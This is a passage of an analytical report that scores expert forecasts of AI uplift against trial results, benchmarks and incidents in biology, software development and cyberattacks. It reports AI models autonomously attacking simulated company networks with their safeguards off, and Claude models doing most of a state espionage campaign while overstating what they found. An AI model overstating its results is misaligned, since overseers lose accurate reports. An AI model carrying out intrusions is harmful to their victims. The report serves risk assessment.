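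Average scores can improve greatly even when none of the plans in a trial is workable. Suppose a plan has ten essential parts and the planner gets each one right 37% of the time. About one plan in 20,000 would contain no errors. At 64% per part, about one in 87 would, which is more than 200 times as many, yet a trial with a few dozen plans would probably contain none. Graders who report only whether a plan would work could therefore miss almost all of that progress, but an average score is a poor measure of how close anyone is to a working plan.

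Zhang and colleagues also found that novices are poor judges of their own answers. When novices said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. Even with AI, a novice who felt certain of every part of a plan would be wrong about more than half of them.

Graders' verdicts on plans are also expert judgments, because nobody carries out the plans. A grader may call a plan unworkable because of a mistake that a persistent person would notice and correct, or may miss a gap that would stop the work. These verdicts are therefore weaker evidence about real attacks than laboratory results, but they cover parts of an attack that would be unethical to test in a laboratory.

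### Why the same belief can look too low and too high

Parry and colleagues' panel expected AI to make novices a little more than twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The table compares that forecast, a ratio of about 2, with several results.

| Task | People | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written and computer tasks | Novices | 5% | 17% | 3.4 |
| VCT | Novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
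| Designing DNA pieces on a computer | Novices | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | Novices | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Anthropic's 2026 written trial (average credit) | Trained biologists | 37% | 64% | 1.7 |
| Three core laboratory tasks | Novices | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The same forecaster, with the same beliefs about the technology, would seem to have underestimated AI on most of the novices' written tasks and overestimated it in the laboratory.

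The difficulty of laboratory work does not by itself explain the smaller ratio. If AI more than tripled the chance of having a correct plan and did not help with the hands-on work, it would also more than triple the chance of finishing, however few people could do the hands-on part. Only the gain in percentage points would shrink. For example, if one in ten people with a correct plan could carry it out, a rise from 5% to 17% in correct plans would become a rise from 0.5% to 1.7% in successes. The laboratory trial's data make a ratio above about 2.6 unlikely, so something besides the difficulty of the hands-on work must have reduced the benefit of AI.

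Part of the answer is that SecureBio built the pathogen and molecular biology tests the way it built the VCT, leaving out anything a web search can answer. A group with only internet access will do badly on such questions, which leaves AI plenty of room to look useful. The laboratory novices, by contrast, were working on common techniques that have good instructions and videos online.

The long virology design task supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper describing the method, and the advantage of AI disappeared. They suggest that participants with the paper only had to read the information rather than search for it. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

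Novices in a laboratory can also see that an experiment has failed and try something else, which a written test does not allow. For example, if a novice gets a step right 5% of the time without AI and 17% of the time with it, the ratio between the two is 3.4. After ten independent attempts, 40% of novices without AI and 84% of those with it would have succeeded at least once, and the ratio would have fallen to 2.1. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks for such retries. The models also made mistakes in planning the cloning task, which eliminated an advantage that should have been easy to gain.

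Starting scores also affect the comparison between novices and experts. Biologists who earn 37% of the credit unaided can improve by a factor of at most 2.7, while novices who start at 5% could improve twentyfold. The ratios alone would suggest that novices benefited more, but the biologists gained more percentage points, 27 against the novices' 12. The trials used different tasks and models, so these results don't settle who benefits most.

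OpenAI's definition of a high rating refers to novices creating a threat, which includes the physical work, but most of the evidence behind its July 2025 decision came from written tests and expert opinion. A forecaster who looked only at what novices could do in a laboratory would have had good reason to give a probability below 30%. To do better than the median, a respondent needed to foresee that OpenAI would act on test scores and expert ratings before anyone had shown that novices could use the help.

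## The 2025 trial of AI help for software developers

Experts also misjudged how much AI would help with harmless work. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers did their normal work, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers themselves predicted beforehand that AI would save a lot of time, but the programmers took longer with it. As in the laboratory trial of novices, the forecasts were of the same quantity that the trial measured, so the two can be compared directly.

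### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.

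The researchers then assigned each task at random, allowing AI on 136 tasks and forbidding it on 110. Tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent correcting code after another developer reviewed it. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or the number of changes, which can go up with AI even if people get no more done. METR avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before the random assignment.

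Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI. Including F adjusts for difficulty, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time due to AI. The adjustment matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The average time was 34% longer with AI before the adjustment and 19% longer after it.

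### What people expected

The 34 economists were mostly academics and PhD students, and the 54 machine-learning experts came from universities and leading AI companies. While the trial was running, METR described it to both groups, including the size and age of each project and how many developers had used AI tools before.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' average forecast | −39% |
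| Machine-learning experts' average forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, and three quarters expected a time saving of at least 20%. At least one economist predicted a slowdown of 82%.

The evidence against a large time saving is much stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. On the logarithmic scale of the equation, the measured result is about eight standard errors (the typical size of chance error) from the machine-learning experts' forecast, but only about two from no effect. An interval slightly wider than the published one would include no effect, and Becker and colleagues got a somewhat wider interval when they allowed for chance differences between developers as well as between tasks.

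METR paid the experts for accuracy. Each predicted the ratio of time without AI to time with AI, and for most of them the payment was $50 times one minus the square of the error. A predicted time saving of 39% meant a ratio of 1.64. The actual ratio was 0.84, so that forecast earned about $18. Payments could not fall below zero, so the rule did not always reward people for giving their true belief, but it gave them a reason to take the question seriously.

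The experts may have relied on earlier studies. Becker and colleagues list two that found people completed coding tasks 56% and 21% faster with AI, but the tasks were artificial. In the first, developers built a very simple web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in AI models' training data. A 39% time saving would have been a sensible guess for such tasks.

The developers greatly overestimated how useful AI would be overall, but they had a fair idea of where it would be most useful. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less help they expected, the more it slowed them.

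### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test the explanations separately with much confidence.

One of the five is excessive optimism. Developers were free not to use AI, so it should not have slowed down anyone who knew when it was unhelpful. The developers' optimism may therefore have helped cause the slowdown by leading them to use AI where they would have been faster without it.

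The setting and the AI's unreliability may also help explain the slowdown. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and they reported that AI did worse in large, complicated code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they kept. In recordings of work done with AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

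The last of the five is tacit knowledge. Developers knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as the odd case a particular line of code was there to handle. The AI had no access to this knowledge, much as the model at Los Alamos lacked information about which buttons the laboratory's machines had.

The researchers found little support for several obvious criticisms of the trial. Developers mostly used leading models of the time. Those who worked in similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor probably did not cause the slowdown. Task times taken from screen recordings gave almost the same result as the times developers reported. Of the 54 recordings examined from tasks where AI was forbidden, only three showed developers using it.

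It is less clear whether practice would have helped. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer initially counted as having more than 50 hours was faster with AI, but a second, who had been slower, later told METR they had more than 100 hours of experience. Including the second developer reduces the apparent gain among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

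### The gap between felt and measured help

The trial barely changed the developers' belief that AI saved them time. Beforehand, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought the saving had been 20%. They did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long the same task took with AI and without it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

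The laboratory novices, by contrast, grew less convinced that AI was helping. A novice can see when cells have died, but a developer who finishes a task half an hour late still has working code and may never notice the delay.

Reports of AI's benefits can also mislead because people do different work when they have AI. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and code. Each document takes an hour, and AI cuts the time for a piece of code from five hours to one. The engineer's old mix of work would go 67% faster. With AI, the engineer writes more code, and that new mix would have taken three times as long without AI, a gain of 200%. But the value of the engineer's output rises by only 124%. An engineer who reports tripled speed is right about the new tasks, but many of them were not worth doing without AI. This can't explain the gap in the 2025 trial, where METR asked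 developers about the same tasks it had timed.

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They also estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. When asked about March 2025, when the trial was under way, the median respondent thought AI had already increased the value of their work by 30%. The respondents were different people from the developers in the trial, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

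METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests this is because its staff knew about the earlier trial, although they may also have taken it too seriously or done different work. If METR is right, learning a measured result corrects people's beliefs better than using the tool does. The laboratory forecasters likewise lowered their estimates sharply once they had seen a result.

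The trial's result weakens expert opinion as evidence, which companies use to judge biological risk. OpenAI's outside experts rated ChatGPT agent after only a few hours with it. The developers in the trial had used AI for much longer, in their own field, and were still wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. The experts may have been more accurate, though, because they were judging the model's answers rather than how much time it saved.

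### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, but the estimate for returning developers moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup.

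METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. In the first trial, one participant had already said they would probably not join another because they did not want to give up AI on half their work.

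In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, cutting the total from 20 hours to 14.5, or about 28%. If the developer submits only the first seven, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, though it notes that the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions chosen to favor AI.

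Many developers also run several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took. In another study, METR (2026) looked at work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code, a coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long it would have taken them without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the actual time. METR treats them as a rough upper limit, partly because people choose to use AI where they expect it to help and partly because the staff's own estimates were lower.

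METR has considered running shorter, better-paid trials and using fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

### Were the forecasters early or wrong?

The experts' forecast was wrong, and the later release of better tools doesn't change that. METR had asked them to predict the result of one trial, run with the tools available in early 2025, and they knew that it involved experienced people working on large projects.

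The same forecast looks better as a prediction of where AI was heading. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models "cause material acceleration", so the experts' forecast of a speedup had probably become correct within a year, though its size is unsettled. A 38% saving lies at the edge of the interval for the returning developers and well outside the interval for the new ones, and even the reanalysis that favored AI found a saving only about half as large.

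AI has improved a great deal since that trial. By May 2026, METR was reporting that agents could finish some software projects that take people days or weeks, and a 38% saving may now be too low for such projects. METR's latest evidence from inside a company concerns the pace of AI development rather than the time a developer saves on a task. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how fast Anthropic was improving its models, though the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's estimate as roughly twice the previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

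Faster coding also doesn't guarantee that a company produces more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity more than they raised output. With agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes, so review became a bottleneck. An expert who correctly estimates how much AI speeds up one step can therefore still misjudge its effect on the whole process, including when forecasting attacks.

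### How far this applies to novices

Unlike the participants in the laboratory trial, the developers were skilled, worked on code they knew well, and could nearly always finish the job. Novices doing unfamiliar work have much more to learn from AI. Developers in METR's trial said that AI helped most on unfamiliar tasks, and one who was using a tool for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues also cite studies in which less experienced workers gained the most. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that AI would fail to help a beginner.

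The two trials also measured different outcomes, with METR recording how long tasks took and Active Site counting how many people succeeded. Taking a fifth longer makes an attacker only slightly less dangerous if the attack still succeeds, and working faster does not help an attacker whose mistake makes the attack fail.

Unreliable advice slowed the developers, who rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking them. Many of the laboratory novices could not recognize bad advice, so the same kind of error made their experiments fail.

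## Cyberattacks: step-by-step judgments against tests and real attacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so judgments about how much AI helps attackers should be easier to check than judgments about biological weapons. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on digital security, has published several such judgments. The most detailed are in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), which grades how much AI would help three types of attacker with five steps of an attack over the next two years.

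### The British grades

| Step | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organized crime | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malicious software and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
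| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Getting stolen data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale runs from minimal to moderate to plain "uplift" to significant. Lateral movement, or moving through a victim's network, got the lowest grade for every type of attacker, tied with toolmaking in the middle column. NCSC expected AI to make existing techniques for this step more efficient, but thought it would still depend on human expertise, so only people who were already capable would gain. Biologists who doubt that a chatbot can help a novice in the laboratory reason similarly.

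Because the grades are words, no scoring rule applies to them. Readers can check the order of the steps and whether AI helped at all, but not whether "moderate" was the right amount of help. NCSC also assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the two years and asked readers to keep that assumption under review, so an analyst whose grade turned out too low could say that a breakthrough had occurred.

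NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025 without a table of steps. NCSC now thought the most significant development would very probably be AI that helps people find and exploit flaws in software. Sixteen months earlier, it had expected AI to help little with that work. In the new assessment, NCSC also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

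The last judgment is easier to convert to a number, because British intelligence analysts share a scale on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

### Putting numbers on each step

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI, an organization that studies how to manage AI risks, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It divided each attack into steps using a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives. Experts then considered an attacker with an AI model able to solve a particular benchmark task, and estimated how likely that attacker was to pass a step after succeeding at the one before. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

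Step-by-step estimation takes a lot of work. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert could make up to 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, each with a range and a written reason. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Language models simulated the experts for the other eight scenarios.

Five objectives accounted for most of the rise in attackers' chances of success, and lateral movement was one of them. That looks like a flat contradiction of NCSC, but the two rankings use different yardsticks. SaferAI gave each step a share of the total change according to

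share of step i = ln(gᵢ) / Σ |ln(gⱼ)|

where gᵢ is the chance of passing the step with AI divided by the chance without it. Suppose AI raises the chance of passing one step from 30% to 45%, and another from 60% to 75%. Each gains 15 points, but the ratios are 1.5 and 1.25, so the harder step gets about 64% of the credit. An analyst thinking in percentage points would call the two equal. Moving through a network can therefore come out near the top of SaferAI's list partly because attackers often fail at it.

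SaferAI also assumed that attackers had full use of an AI model's abilities, with no safeguards, while NCSC considered what attackers would manage in practice by the end of 2025. The ranking covers all nine scenarios, so it mostly reflects the simulated experts.

One human expert gave an estimate only a third as large as the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The human experts agreed far more closely on the chance of passing a step than on the number of attackers or the damage they would do. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. Overall, the increase in risk that the human experts expected was sometimes more than ten times what the simulated experts expected.

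In two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce expected harm, because unreliable tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. SaferAI thinks this result partly reflects how the language models expressed uncertainty. It also warns against reading any of its results as forecasts.

### The hacking benchmark that forecasters underestimated

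Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. The AI Digest survey asked about OpenAI's risk ratings and also had respondents predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Best score when respondents answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
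| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 to 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

Some starting scores changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. On Cybench, respondents expected the best score to rise by 27 percentage points, but it rose by 47. Cybench has 40 tasks, so they underestimated the gain by about eight tasks.

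A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and from these explanations Epoch AI drew two likely causes of the error. Many respondents called the benchmark hard without extending the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw scrutiny by suggesting that a model could carry out attacks. These respondents may have misjudged what companies would publish rather than what the models could do.

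One miss out of five doesn't show that hacking ability is especially hard to predict, because some benchmark had to be the least well predicted. It also doesn't show which forecasters understand the subject. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the group's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 and did particularly well on Cybench. On the questions where they did worst, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, they had expected more progress than occurred. Forecasters who expect fast progress everywhere will do well on the benchmark where progress was fastest, whether or not they know much about cybersecurity.

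The error also affects SaferAI's estimates for "current" AI, which assumed a model that could solve 55% of Cybench, the level its researchers took as the best in October 2025. The best score had reached 82% by the end of the year, so the estimates already applied to an older generation of models when SaferAI published them in December.

### Simulated networks

A competition task tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion may need dozens of steps in a row. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore builds simulated company networks for AI models to attack. According to AISI, the tests start after the attacker has gained a foothold, so they cover lateral movement, which NCSC had graded lowest, and leave out the deception of employees, which it had graded highest for novices. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for deception either, so the step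 where NCSC expected AI to help most has the least test evidence.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first complete success on The Last Ones, a network that requires 32 steps. AISI thinks these would take a human expert about 20 hours. Harder networks and stronger models came later.

| When AISI reported it | Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
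|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
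| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the May figures. Successes rose from three in ten attempts to six, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 18% of the time. Long chains of steps also make small improvements look larger. If the 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finishes three times in ten would pass each step 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes six times in ten would pass each step 98.4% of the time.

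In the December result, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate under the same conditions is very probably above 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its builders left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own.

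The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The Last Ones also had no penalty for setting off security alerts. The lack of defenders probably matters most, because a company that notices an intruder can lock them out. Safeguards matter less to an attacker who uses an open model, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the best models' latest jumps.

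The same generation of models still fails many challenges in other tests. The security company Irregular gives models real software and hardware to attack. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite".

### How the judgments fared against the tests

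NCSC's low grade for lateral movement was reasonably accurate for most of the two years it covered. AISI recalls that the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks in the spring of 2024, and that no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. A model first took over a whole simulated network about three months after the two years ended. Anyone still relying on NCSC's table in 2026 would have been badly misled about lateral movement.

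The tests can't strictly show whether the grade was right, even within the two years, because NCSC graded how much AI would help human attackers and AISI measured what a model does alone. An uplift trial on the same network would measure that help.

NCSC's 2025 judgment that a "fully automated, end-to-end" attack was unlikely "to 2027" is hard to score. The models needed no human help to attack Zero Energy, a simulated hardened network, but they started inside it and faced no defenders. If Zero Energy counts as such an attack, a forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49. If it doesn't count, and nothing else does before the period ends, the score is 0.09. It's also unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself. NCSC partly hedged its judgment by adding that technical surprise was likely.

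NCSC's reaction suggests that the result surprised the agency, which had helped AISI design the harder networks. It responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and advised organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI staff spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to hold for some time (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*), but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI tried them.

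Extending a trend line also underestimated progress. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year at the old rate and 5.9 times as long at the new one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then landed well above both trends and had outgrown AISI's set of tasks, so The Decoder describes reliable forecasting as uncertain. Still, the survey respondents who ignored the trend in Cybench scores would have done better by following it.

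### What attackers have done with AI

In 2024, NCSC was most confident about the overall effect. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years, which on the British scale means a probability of at least 95%. It said it would look for attacks becoming more numerous, complex and damaging as evidence. This is a weak test because new criminal groups, a war or badly secured software could also cause all three changes, and NCSC gave no figure for the growth it would have expected without AI.

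Later observations are mixed. After June 2026, software makers fixed flaws at a record rate, partly because AI was finding more of them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, though experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws more often (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, NCSC said it had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

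These reports can all be true. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month, and the number that use AI grows from 50 to 250 while the total stays the same. AI-assisted attacks have risen fivefold, but victims are no worse off unless those attacks do more damage. A count of AI-assisted attacks can include attacks that would have happened without AI.

NCSC has been more clearly right about how AI would change attacks. In 2025, it expected AI to speed up familiar techniques rather than create new kinds of attack. In November 2026, it found that attackers were exploiting well-known weaknesses with security-testing software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Horne likewise blamed flaws that organizations had tolerated for too long. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin notes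 that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

AI companies also publish evidence from misuse of their own models. Google and OpenAI both reported in 2025 that attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar work faster. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that its Claude models did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated what it had found, which got in the way of full automation.

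That campaign fits NCSC's judgment, made six months earlier, that skilled people would stay involved, though they did much less of the work than "involved" might suggest. It is harder to reconcile with the estimate from SaferAI's simulated experts that AI would make top-level espionage slightly less effective. But the attackers' choice to use Claude doesn't prove that it helped them, since the programmers in METR's trial also chose to use AI where it slowed them down.

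### Limits of incident reports

None of these reports includes a comparison group. A company can show that an attacker used its model at a certain step, but not whether the attacker would have failed, or taken longer, without it. The reports therefore can't confirm or refute a judgment about uplift at any step.

Investigators also see only some attacks. SaferAI points out that attackers publish little and mostly boast of successes, while victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations and can only disclose intrusions they have noticed. An AI company can see misuse of its own models, but not of an open model running on an attacker's computer. Careful attackers are presumably harder to catch, so the known cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are.

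Changes in how well a company detects misuse can look like changes in misuse itself. If 1,000 people misuse a model every year and the company's detection rate improves from 5% to 15%, the number of reported cases triples from 50 to 150 with no change in misuse. Publishing the estimated detection rate along with the cases would remove some of this ambiguity but might also help attackers.

The publishers of these reports also have their own interests. A report that a company's model ran most of an espionage campaign shows that the company is watching for misuse, and it also advertises the model's abilities. A victim may prefer to blame an AI-driven attack rather than an old flaw that nobody fixed. Government agencies want organizations to take security more seriously. The reports are still worth considering, but details that work against the publisher's interest, such as Anthropic's admission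 that Claude exaggerated its findings, deserve more weight.

Few of the reports sort incidents by step in a way that allows comparison with NCSC's table or SaferAI's models. SaferAI started from a list of attack types that researchers had compiled from Google's incident data. Because the list's categories, such as phishing, each describe a single part of an attack, SaferAI had to work with security experts to put together complete sequences.

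The same difficulty applies to the forecasts in NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, NCSC thinks attackers will likely use AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across essential services such as energy and water. This forecast would be much easier to score in 2028 if NCSC said now how many incidents count as "at scale" and how it will decide whether AI made them possible.

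### Why quiet years say little about biology

For biological attacks, there are no such incidents to argue about. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. Suppose the true risk is one of these two figures and stays the same every year. The chance of n years without an epidemic is 0.997ⁿ under the lower figure and 0.985ⁿ under the higher one. The quiet years favor the lower figure by ten to one when

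(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ = 10

n = ln 10 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) = 2.303 / 0.0121 ≈ 190

| Years without an epidemic | Chance if the yearly risk is 0.3% | Chance if it is 1.5% | Odds in favor of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 190 | 57% | 6% | 10 to 1 |

The experts' estimates cover only 2028, so if the event they estimated doesn't happen that year, the odds will move by about 1%. Nobody will collect 190 comparable years of data, because AI, medicine and the number of people who can make a virus will change long before then.

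Frequent events are far more informative. If one expert expects 1,000 successful ransomware attacks a year and another expects 1,500, and the attacks are independent, about nine days of complete records would typically favor the right expert by ten to one. Those records would show how many attacks there are, but not how many AI made possible.

A single biological attack would also be much stronger evidence about the yearly risk than a year without one. An attack is five times as likely if the yearly risk is 1.5% as it is if the risk is 0.3%, and it would take about 133 years without an attack to cancel that evidence.

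## How much weight the record leaves for expert judgment

The forecasts compared with results so far come from five groups: the panel that named a date for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the respondents to the AI Digest survey, the panel that predicted the laboratory trial, the experts who predicted METR's programming trial, and NCSC's analysts. The table shows medians or averages where many people answered.

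| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a model would match the best team of virologists on the VCT | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too late |
| Best Cybench score by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating in 2025 | 30% | It did | Too low |
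| Novices completing the laboratory tasks with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% | Too high |
| Novices completing them with AI | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| Programmers' time per task with AI | 38% to 39% less | 19% more | Overestimated AI's help |
| AI's help with moving through a victim's network, 2024 to 2025 | Minimal or none | No model took over a simulated network until April 2026 | Roughly right, then quickly out of date |

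Forecasts of models' scores were often too low, and forecasts of what people would achieve with AI were too high, but this doesn't justify raising every forecast about models and lowering every forecast about people. For example, a correction based on Cybench would have made the forecast for SWE-bench Verified worse. The best Cybench score rose by 47 points, about 1.7 times the 27 points respondents expected. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3, and respondents expected it to reach 88%. Multiplying that expected gain by 1.7 gives a forecast of about 100%, much further from the result than the original forecast.

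Scaling down the forecasts about people works no better. Experts expected AI to save programmers time, but the tasks took 19% longer. Halving that forecast still gives a 19% saving, and scaling it by any other fraction would also give a saving.

The table also can't show how often experts are wrong in general, because four of its nine rows come from one survey and survey organizers tend to ask about things they find uncertain.

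### The 2022 tournament

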